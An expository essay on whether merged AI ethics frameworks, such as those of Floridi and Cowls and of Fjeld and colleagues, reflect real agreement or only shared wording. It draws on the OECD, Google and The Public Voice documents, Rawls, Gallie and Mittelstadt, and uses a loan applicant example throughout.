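# What gets lost when many AI ethics frameworks are merged into one

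## AI principle documents and the efforts to merge them

A principle document is a published text in which an organisation states the values or principles that artificial intelligence should follow. It is usually a short list of headings, such as fairness, privacy and safety, with a sentence or a paragraph under each. Companies, ministries, data protection authorities, professional societies, trade unions and campaign groups have written them, mostly since 2016. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84. Governments also publish national AI strategies, which mix principles with plans for research and industry. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, counted 95 countries that had one by the end of 2025.

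### Three documents

In 2018, Google published AI principles that listed seven objectives, including avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and four kinds of application it would not build, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The company described the principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". In February 2025, Google replaced them with *Our AI Principles*, which has three broad headings (bold innovation, responsible development, and collaborative progress) and no list of excluded applications.

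In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. It has five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations on national policy. The member states revised it in 2023 and 2024. By the second revision, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed it, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. Its stated purpose is partly economic, as the member states wanted a stable policy environment in which people trust and adopt AI.

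A third text came from campaigners. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, set up the Public Voice coalition in 1996 (Think Digital Partners, 2018). The coalition's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) list twelve rights, obligations and prohibitions, including bans on secret profiling and on general-purpose scores that a government assigns to its citizens. More than 250 organisations and experts from over 30 countries endorsed the guidelines in October 2018, according to EPIC's Rotenberg (2018). The coalition wanted legislators to write the guidelines into national law and international agreements.

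### Why people wanted one list

By early 2018 Jessica Fjeld, a lawyer at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, felt that she was hearing about a new set of AI principles every other day. In an interview, Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she recalled skimming each one, recognising some of the vocabulary and wondering how similar the documents really were. She wanted a way to compare them, which led to *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020). It is a merging study, meaning one that compares many principle documents and reduces them to one list, and it sorted 36 documents under eight themes. Other teams did similar studies at about the same time and came up with different lists.

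One motive for merging the documents was to guide the people who build and deploy AI. A developer cannot follow dozens of codes, and one who is free to choose among them can pick the most convenient. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, called the worst outcome a "market for principles", where organisations shop for whichever set appeals to them. Dotan (2021), in *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles*, listed similar hopes for a core set, which might save organisations from writing their own principles from scratch, stop them from choosing only the ones that suit them, and give legislators principles to base regulation on.

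Legislators were the other intended readers. Floridi and Cowls worried that lawmakers and standards bodies would lose time sorting through the declarations, and they offered their five principles as a basis for laws, technical standards and codes of practice. Governments also wanted rules that would work across borders. The OECD asks its adherents to cooperate on "interoperable" policy, and in June 2019 G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

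Some of these purposes require a more precise list than others. Diplomats can make some progress with a sentence that everybody is willing to sign, but an engineer deciding what a screen will display, or an official deciding whether a company has broken a rule, needs to know what the sentence requires.

### Agreement in wording and agreement in substance

Two parties agree in wording when they endorse the same sentence or label, and in substance when they would require and forbid largely the same things in particular cases. People can agree on the wording of Aristotle's rule that like cases deserve like treatment without agreeing on its substance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a principle that people accept but that settles nothing, because they disagree about which likenesses matter. One university may rank applicants by exam marks, and another by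 how far each applicant exceeded the average at her school. Both sincerely treat like applicants alike, but they admit different people.

Documents can also contain similar commitments under different labels. In Google's 2018 principles, the word "transparency" appears only in relation to the use of personal data, under the privacy heading, while the promise to give people "relevant explanations" is under accountability. Someone comparing documents label by label could miss that Google and the OECD were asking for similar things regarding explanations.

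Agreement in substance is also a matter of degree, which is why the definition includes "largely". Two parties might give the same answer in nineteen cases out of twenty and disagree bitterly about the other one.

### One label, five ways to differ

Almost nobody rejects the idea that AI should be transparent. Suppose a bank's AI screening system turns down a woman's loan application, and she asks why.

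The parties may first differ over what "transparency" means. It could require the bank to tell the applicant that a machine was involved, to explain in general how the system works and where it fails, to give the reasons for this particular refusal, or to let an outside auditor see the code. The OECD's principle covers the first two with little qualification. It is more guarded about the reasons for a decision, since those responsible should provide plain information about the data, factors or logic "where feasible and useful". The Public Voice gives every individual a right to know the basis of a decision that concerns them, including the factors, logic and techniques that produced it. A bank that displayed the notice "an automated system assessed your application" would meet part of the OECD's principle but almost none of The Public Voice's.

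The documents may also differ over the reason for transparency. The OECD's member states present trust as a key condition for the spread of AI, though they also want people to be able to challenge a harmful output. The Public Voice, in a memorandum explaining its guidelines, gives independent accountability as the aim. A United Nations report to the General Assembly appeals to both trust and rights, including the right to a defence against a decision made with AI. Often the reason makes no difference to the result, because a clear and honest explanation serves all these aims. It matters when the aims call for different explanations. A reassuring summary may be enough to secure a rejected applicant's trust, but to contest the refusal she needs to know which factor actually counted against her.

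*Scope and addressee* are easy to overlook because a merged list tends to drop them. Google's principles applied only to Google, so if the bank had built its own system, they placed no duty on anyone in the story. The OECD addresses all "AI actors", including anyone who deploys or operates a system, so its principles cover the bank. The Public Voice addresses public and private institutions, but only for systems that affect people's rights, which would cover a loan but probably not a film recommendation. Laws differ in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that India's Right to Information Act applies only to the state, so it would not help against a private bank.

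The two documents can also differ on *priority in a conflict*. The bank might reply that a full list of factors would teach fraudsters how to pass the screen. The OECD does not rank its principles, which it treats as complementary and to be considered as a whole, so the bank's objection would be weighed under phrases like "appropriate to the context". The Public Voice states its right without exceptions, but it also obliges institutions to secure their systems against attack, and its guidelines contain no rule for deciding which gives way. A sharper conflict arises if nobody can explain the decisions of the most accurate screening model. Under the OECD's wording, the bank could argue that an explanation is not feasible. The Public Voice concedes in its memorandum that an individual may be unable to interpret an explanation, but insists that one must be possible. On that reading, the bank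 would have to use a different model.

The last difference is the *means of enforcement*. An OECD recommendation is not legally binding. Governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it, and an OECD committee reports periodically on their progress. Google judged its own compliance, and the text it now publishes contains neither the word "transparency" nor a promise of explanations. The Public Voice has no power over any bank, so it appeals to legislators. By contrast, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is law. It requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system and that synthetic content be marked.

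The newest evidence on how common such gaps are in real documents comes from Faveri and Bhasin, who coded 74 national AI strategies, assigning passages to categories they could count. Ethical use of AI appeared as a principle in 68 strategies, and human rights appeared as a goal in 23. Fewer than 35 included human dignity or diversity and inclusion, and fewer than 30 proposed public consultations or concentrated on legislation and regulation. Faveri and Bhasin describe this as divergence within convergence, meaning that governments use similar high-level language but differ on how to put it into practice.

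A strategy that omits human rights may come from a country whose constitution already protects them, so its silence is weak evidence of disagreement. The coding also recorded only whether a strategy mentioned an idea. The count of 68 therefore shows that ethical language is nearly universal in these strategies, but not whether any two of the 68 governments would treat the loan applicant alike.

### What law offers as a comparison

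Lawyers have long merged differing sources into single texts. In the United States, the judges of each state have built up much of the law of contracts, property and accidents case by case, and the states do not always agree. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, writes restatements, which set out this judge-made law as one ordered set of rules. Restatements are addressed mainly to courts and aim to give the law as it stands "or might appropriately be stated by a court" (American Law Institute, 2025), and the quoted words leave room for change. The institute's style manual, excerpted on its blog The ALI Adviser, describes two impulses in the work, one to repeat the existing law and one to reformulate it, which makes the law clearer while subtly transforming it. Where the states are divided, the drafters have to pick a rule. Richard Revesz, a former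 director of the institute, wrote on the blog that drafters who pick the minority rule must say so openly and give their reasons.

Harmonization is the effort to give several countries the same or similar legal rules, by treaty, directive or model law. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts rules for international trade, says it looks for solutions acceptable to states with different legal systems and levels of development. Specialists sometimes reserve "unification" for adopting one common standard and use "harmonization" for making national laws more alike. Estrella Faria (2023), in *UNCITRAL the organization*, uses "harmonization" for both, which is more convenient.

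Both kinds of project resemble a merging study, in that a small group of drafters turned many differing sources into one text. They are worth studying because courts then had to apply the text to real disputes and published their reasons. Decades of judgments show whether the common wording led to common results, and how it affected the courts that used it. Balganesh (2022), in *Relying on Restatements*, argues that restatements imitate the form of statutes although they have a different kind of authority, and that courts, drawn to the statute-like wording, have often unintentionally limited their own power to develop the law.

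The comparison is weak in one important respect, which is that judges have authority and most principle documents bind nobody. The parties to a case must obey the ruling, a higher court can correct a lower one, and judges have the power to settle the meaning of a word that was first chosen as a vague compromise. The loan applicant has no tribunal that could rule on the sentence "AI should be transparent". A merging study also starts from declarations that may never have decided anything, rather than from decided cases, as a legal restatement does.

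The legal evidence is therefore more useful where courts disagreed than where they agreed. Courts that came to read a common text the same way may have done so because of their authority, so companies interpreting a principle on their own might not reach the same agreement. But if courts diverged despite having authority and publishing their reasons, there is little reason to expect companies and ministries with neither to do better.

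There are three views on what organisations have agreed on when they all endorse the same short list. The first is that they share commitments as well as words, and that their remaining differences are details of application. The second is that they agree only on the words, and that the broad labels hide disputes that will return as soon as anyone has to decide a case. The third is that the agreement is shallow but still useful, because people who disagree about reasons or hard cases can cooperate on what they do share.

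## The view that the agreement is real

Most of the evidence that organisations share commitments as well as words comes from two merging studies.

### Six documents and five principles

Floridi and Cowls picked six documents. Each was less than three years old, dealt with AI in society as a whole, and came from a reputable organisation of at least national scope:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, developed with the people at its January 2017 conference
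- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, which came out of a forum at the University of Montreal in 2017
- the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, a report to which the engineers' association IEEE had 250 contributors
- a 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission
- five principles for an AI code that a committee of the British House of Lords proposed in 2018
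- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups

They left out five of Asilomar's principles, which concerned the conduct of research, and five of the Partnership's eight tenets, which were largely about its own work. That gave them 47 principles, which they sorted under five headings.

Four of the headings come from medicine. In 1979 Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles of medical ethics, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Beneficence is the duty to do the patient good, and non-maleficence the duty not to harm. Autonomy means respecting the patient's own decisions, and justice means distributing the benefits and burdens of care fairly. Suppose a surgeon could offer an elderly man a risky operation. Beneficence covers the years it might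 give him, and non-maleficence covers the chance that it kills him. Respecting his autonomy means letting him refuse. Justice is relevant if another patient needs the same operating theatre. The principles identify what the surgeon should consider, but she still has to weigh the considerations herself.

Floridi and Cowls thought that bioethics resembles digital ethics more closely than any other branch of applied ethics, because both deal with new kinds of agents, patients and environments. In their version, beneficence covers well-being, dignity and the state of the planet, while non-maleficence covers privacy, security and caution about what AI might become capable of. Justice covers shared prosperity, solidarity and avoiding unfairness. Autonomy becomes a rule about delegation: people keep the power to choose which decisions to hand to a machine and to take them back.

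Floridi and Cowls added the fifth heading, explicability, themselves. All six documents contained some demand to understand AI systems and hold someone to account for them, under names such as transparency, accountability and intelligibility. The new principle covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. They argued that the other four principles depend on it. People need some understanding of what a system is doing to tell whether it does good or harm, and to decide sensibly what to delegate to it. If it causes a serious injustice, they need to know whom to hold accountable.

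Four of the six documents covered all five headings. The Partnership's tenets covered four and the IEEE's principles three, for a total of 27 out of a possible 30. Floridi and Cowls called this overlap "impressive and reassuring", but warned that the documents often used similar terms to mean different things.

### Thirty-six documents and eight themes

Fjeld and colleagues had a larger and more varied sample of 36 documents, which included principles from individual companies, governments and advocacy groups. By coincidence, they also found 47 principles, but theirs were categories they had built from the documents. They grouped these under eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. The privacy theme, for instance,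 includes separate principles on consent and on a person's right to have data corrected or erased. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, and human control in about two thirds.

Fjeld and colleagues suggested that the eight themes may be the "normative core" of a principle-based approach to AI governance, meaning the concerns that organisations writing such documents were converging on and that a new document could be expected to address. They limited the claim to the communities that had produced the documents and regarded principles as a starting place for governance. When the Berkman Klein Center (2020) asked Fjeld for the main takeaways, she mentioned the "convergence around general themes" among documents from the private sector, governments and advocacy groups.

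The two lists fit together fairly well. Privacy and safety belong under non-maleficence, and transparency and accountability make up explicability. Fairness corresponds to justice, human control to autonomy, and the promotion of human values to beneficence. Only professional responsibility has no obvious place among Floridi and Cowls's five. A defender of real agreement can therefore say that the two teams grouped the same material under five headings and eight without disagreeing about it.

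### From a shared list to shared values

The argument built on these findings has four steps:

1. Organisations with different interests name the same few concerns.
2. They would be unlikely to do this unless they shared some values.
3. Even a broad principle rules some conduct out.
4. So the shared list has content, and those who endorse it agree on more than words.

There is good evidence that the same concerns recur. Google and the campaigners of The Public Voice both included fairness, accountability and safety in their lists. It is harder to say how different the interests behind the documents were. Floridi and Cowls acknowledged that all six of their documents came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies, and none was a company's own code. Fjeld and colleagues' sample largely meets this objection. The argument also depends on the authors not having copied their lists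 from one another, which is a separate problem.

The inference from shared concerns to shared values is weaker. A company has reason to mention fairness even if it does not care about it, because leaving it out would look bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 in 100 companies that care about fairness include it in their principles, and that 95 in 100 companies that do not care also include it. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a particular company cared should raise that to only 51 per cent after finding fairness in its document, so the mention is almost no evidence. A promise that means turning customers away, such as Google's 2018 commitment not to build certain weapons, is better evidence, because a company that did not care about the matter would be less likely to make it.

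Defenders can reasonably reply that if even indifferent companies feel obliged to profess fairness, the people they are addressing, such as customers, employees and legislators, presumably value it. That would be a real agreement among the public, but a company responding only to pressure might ignore it when nobody was checking.

The authors may also have named the same concerns because they were writing about the same technology. AI systems that learn from large amounts of data are often hard to understand and often reproduce the biases in that data, so anyone who writes about them is likely to mention explanation and bias. This shows a useful agreement on which questions to ask, but the authors may still answer them differently. Under beneficence, Floridi and Cowls group the Montreal Declaration's concern for "all sentient creatures" with the IEEE's priority for human well-being. Both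 organisations sincerely value well-being, but they disagree about whose well-being matters. If an AI system let a poultry farm keep more birds in less space and sell cheaper eggs, it might count as a benefit under the IEEE's principle, while under Montreal's the hens' suffering would count against it.

### What an endorsement rules out

A company that sells software for screening job applicants might endorse all five principles and then discover that the software marks women down for reasons unrelated to the job. It could no longer defend selling the software by saying that fairness is not a vendor's concern. It could not tell a rejected applicant that nobody is responsible because the machine decided. It also could not secretly sell applicants' personal details or design the software so that no employer could overrule it.

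So the list does have content, because a company that endorses it can no longer hold any of these positions without contradicting itself. But laws in many countries already prohibited sex discrimination in hiring and the secret sale of personal data, so on those points the principles added little to the company's existing obligations.

The company can still defend many choices, such as using the statistical measure of fairness that suits its product, showing its reasons to an auditor but not to applicants, or selling a system that replaces all of an employer's recruiters. In each case it can appeal to something else on the list, such as security or the benefits of cheaper hiring. The endorsement mostly restricts which excuses the company can give. It can still say that something else mattered more, but it can no longer say that an item on the list doesn't matter.

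Some of the original documents ruled out more than the merged list does. The House of Lords committee proposed that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". Read literally, this forbids a drone that selects and kills its own targets. Floridi and Cowls placed the committee's sentence under their merged principle of autonomy. Under that principle, people should keep the power to decide what to delegate, and may give up control for overriding reasons such as efficacy. A defence ministry that knowingly handed target selection to a drone, and kept a way to take it back, could claim to satisfy the merged principle while breaking the committee's. The ministry might still have trouble with the merged list's principle of non-maleficence, but it could argue about how to weigh the harms, which the committee's rule does not allow.

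The conclusion therefore holds in a modest form. Organisations that endorse the list have given up some positions they could otherwise have taken, but few organisations would have defended most of those positions in public anyway.

### Overlapping consensus

The OECD and The Public Voice want transparency for partly different reasons, but a defender of real agreement can accept this. The American political philosopher John Rawls argued that people with opposed moral outlooks can fully agree on political principles, each for their own reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) compared the shared principles to theorems that different doctrines reach from different premises.

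His model case has three parties who all support a constitution that protects basic liberties. One supports it because her religion teaches toleration, another because he holds a general liberal philosophy like Kant's or Mill's, and the third because she finds the political values sufficient in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives a similar case from history. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared a right to religious freedom and based it on the dignity of the human person as known through revelation and reason. An atheist can defend the same right without accepting the revelation.

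However, Rawls required much more than a shared vocabulary. The parties must agree on a moral conception, support it on moral grounds, and continue to support it even if the balance of power between them changes. He contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement like a treaty between rival states, which each side keeps only while doing so is in its interest. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should enforce the true religion. Where they tolerated each other, it was because neither could win, and either side would have stopped if it had become dominant.

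One way to apply Rawls's test is to look at whether organisations keep their principles when their circumstances change. Google dropped its list of excluded applications in 2025, when the market for AI was far larger than in 2018. This is what one would expect if its commitment depended on circumstances. But it is only one case, and a company that had changed its mind on moral grounds could have done the same.

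Rawls also thought that the parties need shared rules for applying what they have agreed, including common standards of evidence. Without them, he wrote, nobody can settle what the principles require in a particular case, and the agreement is "worthless". The merged AI lists have no such rules. This requirement may be too strict for AI principles, since Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a constitutional democracy, where citizens must live under one set of laws. But that context also makes his idea harder to apply to AI, because he expected citizens to build their consensus from a political tradition they already shared, and the companies, campaigners and governments that write AI principles have no single tradition of that kind.

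Martin and Schmidt (2023), in *Where Law and Ethics Meet*, nevertheless applied the idea to AI. They compared six ethics guidelines with five legal proposals and international instruments, looking for keywords that the texts presented as values, principles, recommendations or requirements. Autonomy, explainability, human rights and justice appeared in both groups, which Martin and Schmidt took as a sign of a "possible overlapping consensus". They also warned against counting words, because a count cannot show how the terms are related and can mislead readers about which ones matter. Traceability, for example, may be a means to explainability, so it isn't necessarily the more important of the two in a document that mentions it many times and explainability once.

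Martin and Schmidt responded to this problem by arranging the keywords into higher and lower levels. That makes the list more coherent, but the researchers chose the arrangement, so it does not show that the organisations would rank the terms the same way. To find an overlapping consensus, one would also need to know why each organisation supports the principles and what it would do if they became inconvenient. Keywords carry little information about either, so they show at most that such a consensus is possible.

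Martin and Schmidt did find that the legal proposals had not turned well-being and beneficence into requirements, although both were common to the main ethics guidelines. They left open whether this was because these principles are hard to measure or because they are not a proper subject for law. Either way, drafters of rules had not yet used beneficence, which Floridi and Cowls found in all six of their documents.

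### Principles as a starting point

In 2022 Elizabeth Seger, a researcher in AI governance, defended principles against the charge that they are too vague to matter. She agreed that "do no harm" does not settle whether a doctor should assist a suicide, but argued that it gives people a starting point for writing a rule. They then have to define the principle, identify the situations where it matters, look at how the problem arises in practice, write guidance for each situation and decide how to enforce it. Each of these steps is slow and open to dispute. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist of technology, doubts that AI developers can manage them as doctors have, because AI development lacks medicine's common aim and established institutions.

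Seger replied that principles can also change the culture of a profession. Doctors once assumed that "doctor knows best", and the principle of respect for patient autonomy helped to replace that assumption. A doctor who has absorbed that principle will make sure a patient understands her options rather than just get a signature on the consent form. Seger hoped that AI developers who now think mainly about efficiency and scale might similarly come to care about fairness and explanation. She wanted principles to support binding rules and did not think they could replace them.

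The medical history is encouraging because it shows that a broad phrase can acquire definite content. It is less clear how much the phrase contributed, since American courts were already requiring doctors to tell patients about the risks of treatment before Beauchamp and Childress published their list. Seger's cultural argument also gives little support to a merged list. She thought the number of principles and their exact boundaries hardly matter, as long as people keep discussing them. If she is right, a profession could benefit from principles its members had never agreed on.

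A more recent exchange ended similarly. Downes (2026), writing about AI in education, argued that no ethics can rest on commonly held principles, because they are too vague to apply, they lack unanimous support, and their own supporters set them aside when circumstances change. Dron and George (2026), in *A matter of principle*, answered that he had mistaken principles for laws. People turn to principles when rules are missing or ambiguous, and principles often conflict, as honesty and kindness do when a friend asks about a bad haircut. In their view, such a conflict does not make either principle empty, and naming them helps people argue about the case.

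This is a good defence of having principles, but Dron and George concede most of what Downes said about consensus. They write that such lists are "seldom if ever" meant to create consensus immediately. They also think that a principle takes its meaning from the community that uses it. The rule against hurting people is different in a boxing ring and in a kindergarten, and everyone in each place knows which version applies. When Dron and George compared general AI principles with those written for education, they classed seven of the twenty on their combined list as specific to education, including sensitivity to children's development and respect for teachers' professional judgement. They used a convenience sample, so the number is weak evidence, but it fits their point that a general list leaves out what matters in a particular setting.

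Dron and George also differ from Floridi and Cowls over explanation, although both pairs defend principles and regard explanation as a means to other moral ends. Floridi and Cowls wanted AI to be intelligible to experts and to ordinary people such as patients and customers. Dron and George think it is enough if experts can explain what a system did, just as people who buy sausages rely on food inspectors and do not test the meat themselves. The bank that turned down the woman's loan application would owe her an explanation she could understand on Floridi and Cowls's view, but on Dron and George's it could send her away once an inspector had approved the system.

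## The view that the agreement is only in the wording

Critics of the merged lists accept that organisations keep naming the same concerns. But they argue that people can share a concern without agreeing on what to do about it, and that a short list makes this easy to miss. Mittelstadt (2019) makes the best-known version of this argument in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. Studies that merged the frameworks had just reported that AI ethics was settling on principles much like the four of medical ethics, and Mittelstadt warned against celebrating a consensus that hides "deep political and normative disagreement".

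### What doctors have and AI developers lack

Mittelstadt concedes that principles have done a lot for medicine by giving doctors, ethics committees and policymakers a common moral language. But he thinks they worked because medicine already had four things that AI development lacks.

One thing medicine has that AI development lacks is a common aim. Doctors disagree about what health is, but they all work for the patient and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. This helps when a principle is unclear. A doctor may not know whether respect for autonomy requires her to mention a very rare side effect, but she can at least ask what would serve the patient. The developer of a bank's loan software has no equivalent question. The bank wants few defaults, the applicant wants a loan, and the developer's company owes its main fiduciary duty to its shareholders. Mittelstadt says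 that this turns ethical decision-making from a cooperative process into a competitive one. Each side has a reason to push for the reading of "fair" that suits it.

Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Later standards gave more weight to patients' own choices, and atrocities such as the Nazi human experiments led to new rules for research. A doctor interpreting a vague principle can therefore draw on a record of cases that earlier doctors got wrong. The codes of the main computing associations are short and theoretical by comparison. Mittelstadt expects developers to find it harder to build up such a record, because they may never learn whom their system harmed and large teams build systems that no single member fully understands.

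Medicine also has routine methods for turning principles into decisions. According to Mittelstadt, doctors rarely appeal to high-level principles at the bedside. They follow hospital policies and precedents that other people worked out with the principles in mind. An AI developer usually has to do this work herself. Researchers have proposed methods for designing technology around values, but have tried them mostly in universities. These methods involve affected people in the design process, but are poor at showing how far the finished product reflects a given value.

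Finally, medicine has legal and professional accountability. A patient can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence, but a programmer expelled from a computing association can keep programming. This affects how people interpret principles, because they risk nothing by choosing a self-serving interpretation if nobody can penalise them for it. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of research on professional codes which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

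However, doctors still disagree about abortion and assisted dying, even with all four of these advantages. These give doctors ways to reach a decision without agreeing. AI's lack of them therefore explains why a shared principle may never lead to a shared decision, but it doesn't show that the organisations disagree in the first place. To show that, Mittelstadt relies on a claim about the concepts in the principles.

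### Essentially contested concepts

Mittelstadt describes fairness and dignity as essentially contested concepts. The term comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) and refers to concepts whose proper use people dispute endlessly. Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or referees, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and each team's supporters insist that their side are the true champions. All the teams learned the game by imitating the same admired model, so the supporters disagree about which features of its play mattered most and are not simply talking about different things.

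Gallie thought that art, democracy, social justice and "a Christian life" all roughly fit this pattern. Each term praises an achievement with several parts, which people can rank in different orders, and nobody can predict how changing circumstances will alter what deserves the praise. Each party knows that others dispute its use of the term and has some appreciation of their criteria. Gallie added two conditions to separate contested concepts from merely confused ones. The parties must recognise a common exemplar, like the admired model in skittles, and their competition must plausibly help to keep the exemplar's achievement alive or develop it.

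This is different from ordinary vagueness, as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron explains in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?* People who argue about whether a shade is blue or green still agree on what is plainly blue. But in an argument about democracy, they may disagree even about the United States. Some consider it a model democracy, while others think no country is a good example if it leaves its worst-off citizens without real power. Settling the borderline cases would not end their argument.

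Philosophers often describe such disputes as disagreements between rival *conceptions* of one *concept*. The concept is the general idea the parties share, and a conception is one detailed account of what it requires. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the example of a parent who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The parent has some unfair acts in mind, but he would accept that he might be wrong about one of them. He wants his children to do what is actually fair, so he has given them the concept without specifying a conception.

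People can sincerely endorse the principle "AI should respect human dignity" and still disagree about what it requires. Suppose a care home is deciding whether to let a resident with dementia talk to a chatbot that speaks in her late husband's voice. The calls calm her. One manager thinks dignity is mainly about sparing people fear and humiliation, so she would approve the chatbot. Another thinks it is mainly about dealing honestly with people, however confused they are, so he would refuse. The same kind of disagreement arises over harm. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate the moral reasoning of AI models, notes that a utilitarian adds up the harms to everyone affected, while a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, whatever the total. Both care about harm, but they can reach opposite verdicts.

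Contestedness is not necessarily a defect. Traisbach (2021), in *Judicial authority, legitimacy and the (international) rule of law as essentially contested*, reads Gallie and Dworkin as holding that it is not something to be "solved". Waldron (2021), in *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept*, argues that a long history of dispute can enrich an idea and serve the purposes people invoke it for. But this benefit depends on the parties knowing that they are in a dispute. The supporters in Gallie's championship know this, but someone who reads "dignity" in a merged list, with no rival conceptions beside it, may not. Gallie's account therefore gives critics a stronger case against the lists for omitting the dispute than for their choice of words.

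Scholars have also used the label "essentially contested" too freely. Waldron searched law reviews and found it applied to more than forty terms, including bankruptcy and motherhood, often to mean only that people argue about them a lot. Karklina (2022) points out that calling dignity essentially contested is tempting because it relieves people of the pressure to define the term. But Mittelstadt's argument would work even if dignity and fairness did not meet all of Gallie's conditions. It requires only that people who now endorse dignity or fairness hold different conceptions of it and would sometimes decide differently as a result.

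### Are the principles meaningless?

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further than Mittelstadt and calls the principles meaningless. One of his examples is the Montreal Declaration's concern for the well-being of all sentient creatures. Information technology helps people communicate and trade, but it also adds to carbon emissions, so it promotes the well-being of some creatures while undermining that of others. Another example is sustainability, since advocates of free trade and deregulation can say that prosperity sustains life on the planet, and even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. Munn cites Floridi's suggestion that AI developers may shop among frameworks for norms that are easy to implement. He thinks companies don't need to, because they can keep the usual words and define them to fit a product they have already planned.

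The Montreal example counts against the word "meaningless". Munn can see that emissions are a problem for the declaration only because he understands what it asks for. The declaration lacks a way to weigh the harm to animals against the benefit to people. The sustainability example is stronger, since opponents use the same word to defend opposite policies, but it shows that the word leaves a great deal open, not that it has no meaning.

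Munn also calls the principles isolated, because the companies and university courses that produce AI developers pay little attention to ethics. He cites interviews at five companies in which all the participants said that ethics was important but that their development practices did not take it into account. In an experiment on software professionals and students, telling participants to consider a computing association's code of ethics made no discernible difference compared with a control group. These results suggest that codes have little influence, but they are weak evidence about meaning, because participants might have understood the code and ignored it, or already agreed with it.

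Finally, he charges that the principles are toothless. In 2019, Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its AI principles, but gave it no power to veto projects.

Munn concludes that writing principles is worse than useless because it uses up money and expertise that could do more good elsewhere. He assumes a fixed pool of resources and gives little evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to better causes. He proposes instead a broader study of power and oppression, together with narrower technical work such as auditing systems, documenting where datasets came from, and reporting how well a model performs for different groups of people. He describes the aims of this narrower work as transparency and accountability, which are two of the most common headings in the merged lists. The words are more useful here because they are tied to tasks, and other people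 can check whether those tasks were done. For example, a standard form for describing a dataset is incomplete if the section on how the data was collected is blank.

### A test for principles

Raphael Max (2026) turns this idea into a general requirement. He argues that people often mistake agreement on labels for agreement on content. In his view, a moral concept is useful only if it is definite enough that people can use it to criticise conduct, so a principle must specify what would satisfy it and what would not. It must also address trade-offs, since an organisation cannot maximise every value at once.

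The sentence "AI should be transparent" does badly on this test, because a bank could claim to meet it with a bare notice that a machine had assessed the applicant. The Public Voice's right to know the basis of a decision does better, since the bare notice would clearly violate it, but the guidelines do not address trade-offs. The OECD's phrase "where feasible and useful" allows for the burden of giving explanations, but it makes failure hard to identify, because the bank itself will usually judge what is feasible. Failure was easier to identify under Google's 2018 commitment not to build weapons, since building a missile would have clearly broken it.

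Max's test measures whether a principle can be used to guide and criticise conduct, not how many people accept it. A more definite sentence will often have fewer supporters. A government that signs the OECD's sentence might refuse to sign The Public Voice's.

Max also argues that a clear principle is incomplete if the people who write it treat implementation as an afterthought. Principles rest on assumptions about what is feasible, what institutions have an incentive to do, what people can measure and how they will respond. Suppose a rule says that a human must review every loan application the software rejects. The rule is specific enough that a bank could violate it. But if the bank gives reviewers thirty seconds per case, and they get into trouble for overruling the software, it can obey the rule without protecting any applicant.

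Researchers have a similar problem with undefined terms. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of research on making AI systems fit human values and social norms, found that papers often use words such as "values", "safety" and "fairness" without saying exactly what they are trying to align. They often don't specify which behaviour they mean, which population counts and why, or how far their results generalise. Research papers are not principle documents, and the researchers may have had definite ideas that they didn't write down. But researchers who build or measure something need definitions more than most signatories do, and even they often leave them out.

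### Three claims that critics run together

Mittelstadt and Munn both say that AI principles are vague, conceal disagreement, and help companies avoid regulation. Each of these claims can be true when the others are false.

People who share a vague principle can still agree on how to apply it. The nurses on a ward might have the rule "be kind to patients", with no definition of kindness. But if they trained together and have worked together for years, they may all treat nearly any given patient the same way.

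Organizations can adopt the same precise rules and still disagree about what to do. Suppose two companies both promise to delete customers' data after thirty days and to keep for five years any records needed to explain a decision. When a decision depends on a customer's data, the promises conflict, and one company might delete the data while the other keeps it. Nobody would discover this difference by reading the promises one at a time.

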